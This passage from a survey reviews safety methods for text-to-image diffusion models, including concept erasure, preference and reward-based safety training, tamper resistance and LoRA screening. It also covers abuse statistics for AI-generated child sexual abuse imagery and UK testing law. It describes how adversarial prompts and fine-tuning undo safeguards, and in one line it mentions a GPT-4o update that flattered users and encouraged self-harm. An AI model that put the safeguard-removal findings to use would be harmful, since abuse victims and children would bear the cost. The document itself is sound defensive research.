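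FLUX.1 lacks the cross-attention layers that distinguish ESD-x from ESD-u, so anyone porting the two methods has to decide how to divide them. There is no correct choice, and the strength of the edit varies widely as a result. In the test by Fan and colleagues, most of the nudity survived ESD-x. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small FLUX.1 test on Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse. ESD removed all three completely but changed other images about six times as much as UCE did, while UCE left the target recognisable in a third of cases.

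Tests of style erasure can also become uninformative on a new model if the unmodified model already scores near zero. Zhang and colleagues erased the styles of Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci and Picasso and checked the results with a style classifier. The classifier's first guess was never the right artist, even for the unmodified FLUX.1, so first-guess accuracy could not show whether erasure had worked. Only the scores that accept the artist among the classifier's top three or five guesses could detect a change, and for Leonardo the unmodified model's top-five score was just 4%.

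A fairer comparison would run each older method at several strengths and compare methods at the same level of damage. Chatthee and colleagues do this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, for the baselines that have a strength setting, but not on FLUX.1. A fairer comparison would also include a negative prompt, which is missing from the main FLUX.1 tables for EraseAnything++, Differential Vector Erasure and HiRM. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, a negative prompt beat nearly every weight edit on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On FLUX.1 [dev], it would need two predictions per step, one fewer than Differential Vector Erasure.

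## 2024 to 2026: safety training with preferences and rewards

Erasure starts from a named concept. Developers of language models mostly use a different kind of safety training, in which the model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Researchers applied this approach to image models, first to make pictures more attractive and later to make them safer. The approach suits harms such as harassment, which no single word or object captures.

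### From ranked answers to ranked images

For a language model, people first compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the main model to maximise

E[r(c, x)] − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

Here r(c, x) is the predicted reward for output x given prompt c. The KL term grows as the trained model p_θ moves away from the reference p_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the term's weight.

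Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on ranked pairs, without a reward model. It assumes that people prefer output w to output l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and sets the reward r to β log(p_θ/p_ref).

An image model cannot easily calculate p_θ for a finished picture, because many denoising paths lead to it. Bram Wallace and colleagues solved this in Diffusion-DPO by using the denoising error instead. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, give the resulting loss, which in slightly rearranged form is

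L = −E log σ(βTλ(t)[r_t(x_w) − r_t(x_l)])
r_t(x) = ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

T is the number of noise levels, and λ(t) is a weight that most papers keep constant. The training code adds noise to both pictures at the same level t, with a separate random draw for each, as *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. The trained model and the reference both predict the noise added to each picture. The reward r_t is positive if the trained model predicts it better than the reference, so the loss falls as the trained model's predictions improve on the preferred picture and worsen on the rejected one.

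Suppose the reference has a squared error of 1.00 on both pictures, and the trained model has 0.95 on the preferred one and 1.05 on the other. The two rewards are 0.05 and −0.05. If βTλ(t) = 10, the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31, down from 0.69 at the start of training. But errors of 1.10 and 1.20 would give the same loss, even though the model would be worse than the reference on both pictures. The formula allows this, so a low loss does not show that the model still draws well.

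Kang and colleagues trained models on Pick-a-Pic v2, a public collection of about 900,000 ranked pairs, and used five automatic judges to compare each model with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Diffusion-DPO won 69% of comparisons on average, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning won 77%. A safety paper that uses DPO should therefore include ordinary fine-tuning as a baseline.

The loss needs only a small change for rectified-flow models. *ColorFLUX* (2026), which uses it to colour old photographs, replaces the noise with the velocity and β with β(1 − t)². The factor (1 − t)² is needed because an error in the velocity corresponds to an error (1 − t) times as large in the noise.

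### AlignGuard: pairs of safe and unsafe pictures

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, used this loss to train models against 723 harmful concepts in the same seven categories as I2P. The method was first known as *SafetyDPO* (2024). It makes its own training pairs:

1. A language model writes image prompts that contain the harmful concepts.
2. A language model rewrites each prompt to remove the harmful content.
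3. The image model that is about to be trained generates a picture from each version.
4. The training code treats the picture from the safe prompt as the preferred one.

The total loss applies DPO to each pair twice, once with each prompt:

L = L_DPO(safe over unsafe, given the unsafe prompt) + L_DPO(safe over unsafe, given the safe prompt)

The first term trains the model to produce the safe image when given an unsafe prompt. This also trains it to ignore part of a prompt, so the second term reinforces the correct response to the safe prompt. Without the second term, the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 32.3 to 30.8.

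Nobody labelled any of the 23,690 pairs by hand, which saved money but left the data somewhat noisy. NudeNet and Q16 flagged only 51% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the unsafe test prompts, so in many pairs both pictures may be harmless. Liu and colleagues wanted the two prompts to differ as little as possible, but they asked for a "very positive" rewrite and allowed it to reverse the original meaning. The model may therefore have learned to prefer cheerful pictures as well as safe ones.

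They trained one LoRA for each of seven categories on a single GPU, which took about two hours per LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 18 hours for XL. To merge the LoRAs, they ran 100 unsafe prompts through each one and recorded which responded most strongly at each neuron. They then copied each neuron from the LoRA that had most often responded most strongly there. On their own test prompts, the merged LoRA left 4% to 9% of pictures flagged, depending on the category, compared with 16% to 22% for a single LoRA trained on all categories.

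| Model and method | Flagged, own test prompts | Flagged, I2P | FID on COCO | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unmodified | 51% | 36% | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Safe latent diffusion | 27% | 19% | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unmodified | 51% | 35% | 70.45 | 34.99 |
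| AlignGuard | 12% | 12% | 71.99 | 34.13 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, unmodified | 49% | 31% | 68.90 | 35.60 |
| AlignGuard | 9% | 8% | 75.20 | 34.67 |

These are large reductions on three models, and I2P was not part of the training data. (The FIDs are high partly because the test used only 3,000 pictures.) AlignGuard's lead over the older methods is harder to interpret, because AlignGuard trained on thousands of prompts and pictures, while ESD-u, UCE and safe latent diffusion received only the names of the seven categories. ESD-u and UCE cannot use the full list of 723 concepts, which ruined the model (FIDs of 117 and 245), but the table does not show that DPO is the reason AlignGuard can. Fine-tuning on the safe pictures alone would have tested that, but it is not among the baselines.

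Language models learn to decline unsafe requests, so Liu and colleagues tried two equivalents of a refusal as the preferred picture. Both were less effective than a paired safe picture, which left 7% of pictures flagged. A black image left 21% flagged, and a warning sign over the unsafe picture left 16%.

The experiment required gradients, a frozen copy of the model, and unfiltered generation of the unsafe examples. In January and February 2025, Liu and colleagues released training data for versions 1.5 and XL, safety-trained checkpoints of all three models, and code to run them. They recommend that developers merge the LoRA into the weights before release, so that users can't simply leave it out. Merging works only for a new model, because the original weights of these three are already public.

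### SafeDiffusion-R1: rewards for the model's current pictures

AlignGuard's pairs show what the model drew before training, so they may not cover the kinds of unsafe pictures it produces as its weights change. Online reinforcement learning avoids this problem by generating and scoring new pictures throughout training. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

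Their reward needs no classifier for unsafe images. It uses HPSv2, a CLIP-style network for predicting which pictures people prefer, with all vectors scaled to length 1. Kumar and colleagues averaged the vectors of five phrases such as "appropriate image" and of three phrases describing explicit content. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the safety direction v. The reward for a picture with vector z_I and a prompt with vector z_T is

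r = z_I · z_T if z_T · v ≥ 0
r = z_I · z_T′ otherwise, where z_T′ = (z_T + αv)/‖z_T + αv‖ and α = 0.5

For a harmless prompt, the reward is therefore the ordinary one for a matching picture. For a prompt on the unsafe side, the reward compares the picture with a safer version of the request. For example, in two dimensions, let v = (0, 1) and z_T = (0.8, −0.6). Adding half of v gives (0.8, −0.1), which rescales to (0.99, −0.12). A picture that matches the original request exactly then scores 0.87, while one that keeps the subject but has no unsafe component, (1, 0), scores 0.99. The image model still receives the original prompt.

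The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also comes from language models. For each prompt, the model generates 16 pictures, and the code converts each reward into an advantage:

A = (r − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

Rewards of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training then makes the denoising steps that produced the better pictures more likely and those that produced the worse ones less likely. This requires knowing each step's probability, which the code can calculate because the sampler adds fresh noise at every step. Training keeps the changes small with a KL penalty and a cap on how much each update can gain from changing a step's probability.

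Training used about 1,900 prompts requesting nudity and 7,100 harmless prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. On I2P, NudeNet's detections fell from 646 to 31, and the share of pictures flagged by Q16 fell from 48.9% to 18.1%. Violence, self-harm and hate fell too, although none of the unsafe training prompts targeted them. A variant without the safe phrases had only 15 detections, but Q16 flagged 33.4% of its pictures. The paper's abstract combines the 15 detections with the 18.1% rate, although no single model achieved both.

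Kumar and colleagues report that the model also became better at following prompts. Its score on GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions, rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. Much of this gain probably came from the harmless training prompts, which imitate GenEval's, since the score was only 44.1% with the nudity prompts alone. The FID on COCO worsened from 37.35 to 52.28. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated pictures and consider FID a poor guide to visible quality here.

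The comparison with AlignGuard is weak. It lists 425 nudity detections for AlignGuard, but these come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and it gives no baseline for the unmodified model. AlignGuard scores 19.8% on the Q16 measure, nearly the same as the new method.

The experiment used no training images, but it needed gradients and control of every sampling step. A full run took about 72 GPU-hours. Kumar and colleagues link to a public code repository.

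### What FID and CLIP score miss

A model can therefore do better on GenEval and worse on FID after the same training. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that FID and CLIP score fail to detect much of the damage safety training does to a model's performance. They used TIFA, a test with 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions about the resulting pictures, such as how many dogs there are or what colour the vase is. A vision-language model answers the questions, and the score is the share it gets right.

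The tests used published checkpoints based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Several of these, including DES, change only the text encoder. DES moves the vectors of sexual prompts towards distant vectors of safe prompts. The last column gives the average attack success rate over five sets of nudity prompts, most of them adversarial.

| Method | TIFA | CLIP score | FID | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
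| Unmodified | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
| SAGE (their own) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1% |
| Safe latent diffusion | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1% |

DES is the best example of a loss that some metrics miss. Its FID is better than the unmodified model's, but its TIFA score is 4.7 points lower. On food prompts, the TIFA score fell by 13 points, while the CLIP score hardly differed between food and other subjects.

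CLIP score ranks the methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie. Readers of the older papers could therefore tell which methods did more damage, but not how much or to what. AdvUnlearn, for example, lost only 2.6 points in CLIP score but 13 points on TIFA. FID is more misleading because it rates DES above the model DES was made from.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text encoder. For B harmless prompts with vectors z_i and mean z̄, they measure the spread

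S = (1/B) Σ ‖z_i − z̄‖²

Training with DES reduced the spread of the prompt vectors to 80% of its original value, and AdvUnlearn reduced it to about 72%. With the vectors closer together, it is harder for the U-Net to distinguish "two dogs" from "three dogs". Under DES, the subjects whose vectors contracted most also had the largest drops in TIFA score, with a correlation of 0.86.

SAGE adds two terms to DES's training. One penalises any contraction below the original spread, and the other preserves the relative similarities between neighbouring prompts. Adding only the first term raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5, which is stronger evidence than the correlation that contraction causes damage. With both terms, the score was within a point of the unmodified model's, and attacks succeeded about as rarely as with DES.

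The result carried over only partly to Stable Diffusion 2.1, where SAGE lost 3.4 points on TIFA and attacks succeeded in 12.2% of cases. AlignGuard's released checkpoint lost 3.2 points, and attacks on it succeeded in 36.5% of cases. Liu and colleagues had found much stronger protection from AlignGuard on version 1.5, where no adversarial method got more than 12% of pictures flagged. The two tests of AlignGuard used different base models and prompts, and a nudity test favors SAGE because it can focus on nudity while AlignGuard covers seven categories. Even so, the retest suggests that AlignGuard's results on 1.5 are a poor guide to its protection on 2.1.

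The study depended on weights published by other groups, and analysing the prompt vectors required access to the text encoders. Yousaf and colleagues built SAGE on DES's public code and link to a project page.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Safety-trained language models sometimes refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. The image models described here cannot decline a request, so they over-refuse by omitting something harmless the user asked for or drawing something else instead. The drop in food under DES is an unexpected case, because the training targeted sexual content.

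Liu and colleagues recognise the risk, and give the example of a kitchen with knives, which is safe, unlike a scene of harassment with a knife. They trained separate LoRAs partly to make such distinctions easier, but their results don't show that the LoRAs learned them. On sexual prompts, the LoRA trained on hate left 11% of pictures flagged, while the one trained on sexual content left 16%. Liu and colleagues suggest that harmful pictures in different categories share visual features. Alternatively, each LoRA may make pictures blander in general, which would also affect harmless prompts.

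In SafeDiffusion-R1, the sign of z_T · v determines whether the reward treats a prompt as safe or unsafe. A request for a classical statue or a breastfeeding leaflet might well be treated as unsafe, and training would then steer the model away from what the user wanted. GenEval would not detect this, since its prompts cover objects like benches and giraffes, and neither would most COCO captions. TIFA is more detailed but also covers everyday subjects. A direct test would compare, before and after training, how often the model follows harmless prompts about bodies, medicine, weapons and conflict.

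### Losing safety through harmless fine-tuning

People who download a model often fine-tune it on their own pictures. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi et al., 2025) tested whether safety edits survive fine-tuning when the new data is harmless and the user isn't trying to remove them. Fine-tuning has raised the rate of unsafe images even in some models trained from scratch.

They applied 11 erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, and smaller selections to 2.1, XL, 3 and FLUX. They then fine-tuned each edited model on about 5,000 captioned pictures from COCO, on captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, or on artistic and medical images. In some runs they trained the whole U-Net, in some only cross-attention, and in some a LoRA. They checked the generated pictures with NudeNet and a newer classifier, LLaVA-Guard. On 250 of these pictures, the two classifiers combined had an F1 score of 0.87 against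 the majority view of three people. None of the 11 erasure methods uses preferences or rewards, so the results don't directly apply to AlignGuard or SafeDiffusion-R1.

The benchmark's name stands for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness, and its overall score is the harmonic mean of the four. Robustness depends on Δh, the rise in the harmfulness score after fine-tuning:

R = 1/(1 + exp(Δh))

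By this formula, a model that fine-tuning doesn't change would score 0.5, but Alam and colleagues treat a score near 1 as the sign of a stable model. The scores are therefore safer to read as rankings than as amounts. The table shows scores for eight of the methods on version 1.5, with higher scores being better.

| Method | COCO, whole U-Net | COCO, LoRA | Other languages, whole U-Net | Art and medicine, whole U-Net |
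|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.259 | 0.335 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.923 | 0.340 | 0.826 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.950 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |

Forget-Me-Not and AdvUnlearn lose the most safety after further training, and RECE and UCE lose the least on COCO. The ranking is nearly the reverse for adversarial prompts, against which Yousaf and colleagues found AdvUnlearn the strongest and RECE much weaker. Resistance to adversarial prompts is evidently a poor guide to resistance to further training. AdvUnlearn is plausibly weak against fine-tuning because it leaves the U-Net unchanged, and fine-tuning could train the U-Net to interpret the altered prompt vectors again.

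Fine-tuning that repairs earlier damage to a model's general ability may also restore what the model was meant to unlearn. Fine-tuning improved the FID by 57 points for AdvUnlearn and 64 for Forget-Me-Not, but by only 1.4 for RECE. EraseDiff, another of the 11, doesn't fit this pattern, because its FID improved by 217 points and its robustness was still 0.726. Whatever the cause, a user who checks only picture quality would see the model improve and have no reason to suspect that it had become less safe.

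LoRA fine-tuning did less harm to STEREO, ESD and SalUn, but not to AdvUnlearn or UCE. Larger LoRAs did more harm, with UCE's score falling from 0.923 at rank 4 to 0.671 at rank 16. The table uses a general set of harmful prompts. On adversarial prompts, UCE's score after full fine-tuning on COCO dropped from 0.942 to 0.384, and RECE's dropped to 0.727.

ESD and UCE kept the same order on all the newer models, including FLUX, where UCE scored 0.910 and ESD 0.682 after fine-tuning on COCO. This is limited evidence that the ranking holds for transformers, because it covers only two methods and they may not port well to that architecture.

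The researchers needed weights they could retrain many times. The paper lists its training settings and uses mostly public datasets, but doesn't link to code. In a small follow-up, Alam and colleagues repeated the original safety edit after fine-tuning. This restored 86% of the earlier safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for Forget-Me-Not, so a company that fine-tunes an edited model should test it again and may have to repeat the edit.

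## 2023 to 2026: modified copies, abuse and the limits on lawful testing

In the study by Alam and colleagues, models lost their safety during fine-tuning that nobody meant to be harmful. Other people deliberately fine-tune open-weight models to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate imagery of adults (NCII). They rely on the same access to the weights as safety researchers, so people disagree about whether publishing weights helps safety on balance.

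*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Users can remove filters and retrain the weights without the developer seeing it, and the developer cannot take the model back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model with more than three million downloads a month.

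Developers may still slow a model's spread if they stop offering downloads, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained in use after Runway's page for it disappeared. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that licences forbidding abuse are hard to enforce, and that one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. It proposes that developers open a model only after showing that it is safe enough, with the degree of openness depending on the risk.

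Their proposal concerns advanced AI in general. It comes late for image models, because capable weights have been public since 2022. Offenders can already use those weights to make abusive images, so withholding a new model denies them only its improvements.

### What the abuse figures count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them. In 2025, its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). That was 14% more than in 2024, according to the charity's press release, *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The other 4,586 items were still images, about 1% of all the abuse images the charity acted on that year, based on the count in the IWF's *AI-generated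 Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

A 14% increase implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of AI-generated still images the IWF found therefore fell by about a third in 2025, and videos account for all the growth. The charity warns that it sees only part of the problem because offenders also keep material offline or share it through encrypted channels.

These counts don't record which model made an image. The evidence about open models comes mainly from offenders' forums, where the IWF found them to be the "tool of choice". Open models run on the user's machine, without moderation or monitoring by a company. Some forums ban members who try to use cloud services, for fear that the activity could identify someone. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open-weight diffusion models as the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. They cite the IWF and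 Hawkins and colleagues (2025), among others, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

Offenders also share LoRA files. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 specialised models, some of which reproduced the likeness of known abuse victims, child actors or young athletes. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Counting images understates the harm of such a file, because anyone who has it can keep making new pictures of the same child.

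The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of child sexual exploitation from the public and from online services. Its reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The 2025 total is hard to interpret without a breakdown.

| Reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| From Amazon's AI services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
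| Users who used AI to alter or engage with an abuse file, with no text prompt included | over 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to tell how | over 133,000 |
| Users who tried to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a prompt | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

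Another version of the page, NCMEC's *Generative AI*, gives the 2025 figure as "more than 400,000", apparently because it leaves out Amazon. This is still six times the 2024 figure, and about 2% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives for 2025.

Even the smaller figure is not a count of AI-generated abuse images, and NCMEC notes that not every report involves making or sharing them. Its staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted reports had labelled only about 11,000. The number of reports also depends on how many companies look for such material and how they report it, and no provider is there to report someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home. NCMEC's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much abuse involves open models, though they do show that people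 also try to misuse hosted services.

### What closing the weights would change

Hosted services with closed weights are also abused, as defenders of open release can point out. OpenAI, whose image models are closed, reports both uploads of CSAM and requests for it to NCMEC, according to the news article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Some attempts to generate it may succeed. But a company that runs the model can block a request, close the account and alert the authorities, so these reports don't show that closing the weights makes no difference.

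Fine-tuning can also undermine the safeguards of closed models. Casper and colleagues note that several studies have done this through the customisation services that companies offer for these models. Those companies can at least inspect the training data and withdraw the service.

The other defence of open release is that outsiders can test tampering only on models they can modify. The study by Alam and colleagues, for example, depended on weights they could retrain. The UK AI Security Institute calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" in a document that also warns of their risks.

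This is a strong reason to keep some models open, but a weaker reason to publish every new one, since researchers already have Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1. It is still some reason to publish new designs, because results from older models may not transfer to them, as HiRM's weak results on FLUX.1 showed. Developers could also give selected auditors full access without publishing the weights. The institute considers such audits and careful selection of training data among the most important techniques for managing open models. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much a particular release adds to what offenders already have and how much public research it allows that private access would not, neither of which the abuse figures measure.

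Developers who do publish their models can take precautions first. Black Forest Labs tests its models before release. It also joined the IWF in March 2025 (IWF, 2025), which gave it access to more than 2.7 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A developer can use these fingerprints to remove known abuse images from training data or to check uploads to its own service, but it cannot make someone who downloads the model run the check.

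### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper resistance measures how much data, computing power and skill it takes to undo a model's safeguards by changing its weights. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) describes two methods for image models, IMMA and GIFT, that train a model in advance so that harmful adaptation works badly. *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to both the U-Net and the decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

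They begin by training the decoder to turn the latents of pornographic images into blank output, and to decode other latents normally. This builds the output filter into a part that the model needs in order to produce any picture. They then protect the decoder and a safety-trained U-Net against fine-tuning, one network at a time:

1. The training code copies the network and fine-tunes the copy on pornographic images for 20 steps, with a randomly chosen optimizer, learning rate and batch size.
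2. It measures how far the copy has recovered the ability to produce such images.
3. It adjusts the original network so that the same fine-tuning would recover less.
4. It adds a loss on harmless images, to preserve normal use.

If θ stands for the original weights and φ(θ) for the weights after simulated fine-tuning, the aim is to minimise

γ E[L_refuse(φ(θ))] + λ L_harmless(θ)

where the average covers the different kinds of fine-tuning, and the code adjusts γ and λ during training. An exact gradient would have to trace each weight's influence through all 20 steps. To save memory, Li and colleagues calculate the gradient at the fine-tuned weights and apply it to the original ones.

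Patronus was first tested without fine-tuning, on 931 sexual prompts from I2P. Four people judged the images, and a prompt counted as a success if any of its five images was unsafe. The success rate was 3% for Patronus, 9% for ESD and 40% for the unmodified model. FID hardly changed, at 23.6 compared with 23.4.

They then fine-tuned the protected U-Nets on 200 explicit images with captions, and used the CLIP score to check whether the pictures matched I2P prompts again. ESD reached 32.5 after one step, and SafeGen, another safety-trained model, reached 34.2 within ten. Patronus stayed at about 17.5, close to the score of a black image. But this measure favours Patronus, because ESD replaces nudity with an ordinary picture, which can still match much of the prompt, while Patronus produces almost nothing. Counting unsafe images after fine-tuning would have been fairer.

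According to the paper's abstract, malicious fine-tuning will not compromise the model. In the stress test, Patronus held against attackers with fewer than 2,000 images and 500 training steps, but beyond that it began to produce occasional unsafe pictures. Li and colleagues calculate that reaching this point takes ten times the data and 25 times the computation needed to defeat earlier defences. These requirements are still modest, since Alam and colleagues used more than twice as many images for their harmless fine-tuning.

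One reason for such limits is that the simulated attack is shorter than a real one. Kang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using a safeguard for people who publish pictures. The owner adds a faint pattern to a picture, which makes the model spoil any attempt to edit the picture. An attacker then retrains the encoder to ignore the pattern. In the table, protection is the visible difference between edits of protected and unprotected pictures (higher is better). Fidelity measures how well the model reproduces ordinary pictures, compared with the original model.

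| Training | Protection before the attack | After 20 rounds of attack | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | | |
| Safeguard only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

After training against attacks of three to five steps, a single round still removed the protection. Training against longer attacks preserved most of it, but made the error on ordinary pictures about 3.3 times as large as with the safeguard alone (a 5.2 dB difference). A second run kept a protection score of only 0.495. The attack changed only the encoder, and nobody had adapted it to this defence. Kang and colleagues describe their result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

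They also assume that the attacker cannot get the unprotected version of the parts they changed. This is untrue of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, so experiments on these models can only show how a developer might protect a future one.

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. The UK AI Security Institute finds that current methods fall well short of this, because a few dozen training examples can undo them within minutes. Its evidence comes mostly from language models, and Patronus does better by its own measures. But once one person breaks a safeguard and shares the altered weights, everyone else can use them without repeating the work.

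### Where the test itself can be a crime

Testers normally check a safeguard by trying to defeat it, but for CSAM the attempt can be illegal. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, write that trying to generate it is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's purpose and even if the attempt fails. None of the erasure and safety-training studies described so far measures CSAM. They measure adult nudity, which is a poor test for the combination of subjects that worried Mostaque.

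In the United Kingdom, it was already illegal to create, possess or distribute AI-generated CSAM. In a policy paper on its Crime and Policing Bill, the government acknowledged that developers could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that a change had worked. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026).

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term covers any program, file or service made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, so it would include a LoRA made for that purpose. There are defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for work by or for Ofcom, the communications regulator. The accused has to prove them,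 and research is not a defence in itself.

The UK government states that the offence is not aimed at AI developers. A general image model isn't adapted for abuse, so publishing one should not fall under the offence. The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing, which checks what a model can do after adversarial fine-tuning, a crucial step for open-weight releases, but a tester who fine-tuned a model to produce CSAM would be making what section 72 forbids.

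The Act therefore gives ministers the power to let approved organisations test models. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), by the Home Office minister, lists CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII among the content this power covers. This coverage matters because the Act also creates an offence for generators of fake intimate images, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains. The governments of Scotland and Northern Ireland wanted the defence to apply there too, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

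A tester gets this protection only through regulations and an authorisation, so a university group can't rely on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* alone. Kingsley Napley gives the start date for section 72 as 29 June 2026, but on 25 August the Act's official text still marked the section as not in force.

No US federal law explicitly bans models made to produce CSAM, according to the IWF. Prosecutors can charge people who produce such images, using CSAM laws if the images depict a real child and obscenity laws if they are wholly synthetic. One district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material, but not its production. The ruling does little to protect testers, because they have to produce images to see what a model can do.

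In March 2026, EU legislators were still negotiating a proposed directive on child sexual abuse that would criminalise creating, fine-tuning, possessing or distributing models designed to produce CSAM. The IWF mentions no exemption for testing in its summary of US and EU law on such models, but this is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Gaussian probing: screening LoRAs without making images

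The legal problem is most pressing for sites that host LoRA files. Civitai reports that users trained hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in one month, and staff cannot legally test a suspicious file by generating images with it. An earlier method audits LoRAs without generating images, but it needs sample pictures of the target concept, so staff cannot use it when those pictures are illegal.

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at MIT, Boston University and the child-protection organisation Thorn, developed Gaussian probing for this purpose. It examines how a LoRA changes the model's internal activations:

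1. Load the LoRA into its base model.
2. Feed in latents of pure Gaussian noise, without a prompt.
3. Run the denoising steps and record the activations in chosen layers of the denoiser.
4. Average the activations, and never pass a latent to the decoder.
5. Give the averages to a simple classifier that has learned from labelled LoRAs.

In its simplest form, with m noise samples ν_j and T steps, the description of a LoRA Δ is

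Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) Σ_j Σ_t H_t(Δ, ν_j)

where H_t is the activation at step t. The result has the same length whatever the LoRA's rank, so files of different sizes are easy to compare. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose random noise deliberately. Optimising the inputs might detect more, but it could also lead towards inputs that would generate CSAM, and a court might regard the search as intent.

The first experiment used no CSAM. The team trained 1,000 LoRAs on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, and tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and FLUX.1 [dev]. They varied the rank, learning rate and other settings at random so the classifier could not tell the two groups apart by their settings. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on compressed versions of the LoRAs' weights.

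Both classifiers separated the groups well. When the test files came from datasets the classifiers had not seen, the weight-based one did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1, and Gaussian probing did better on Stable Diffusion XL. But the weight-based classifier could also distinguish two collections of harmless pictures, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise datasets. Gaussian probing was close to chance at this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1, as expected if it responds to the content. On XL it seemed to respond to both the content and the dataset.

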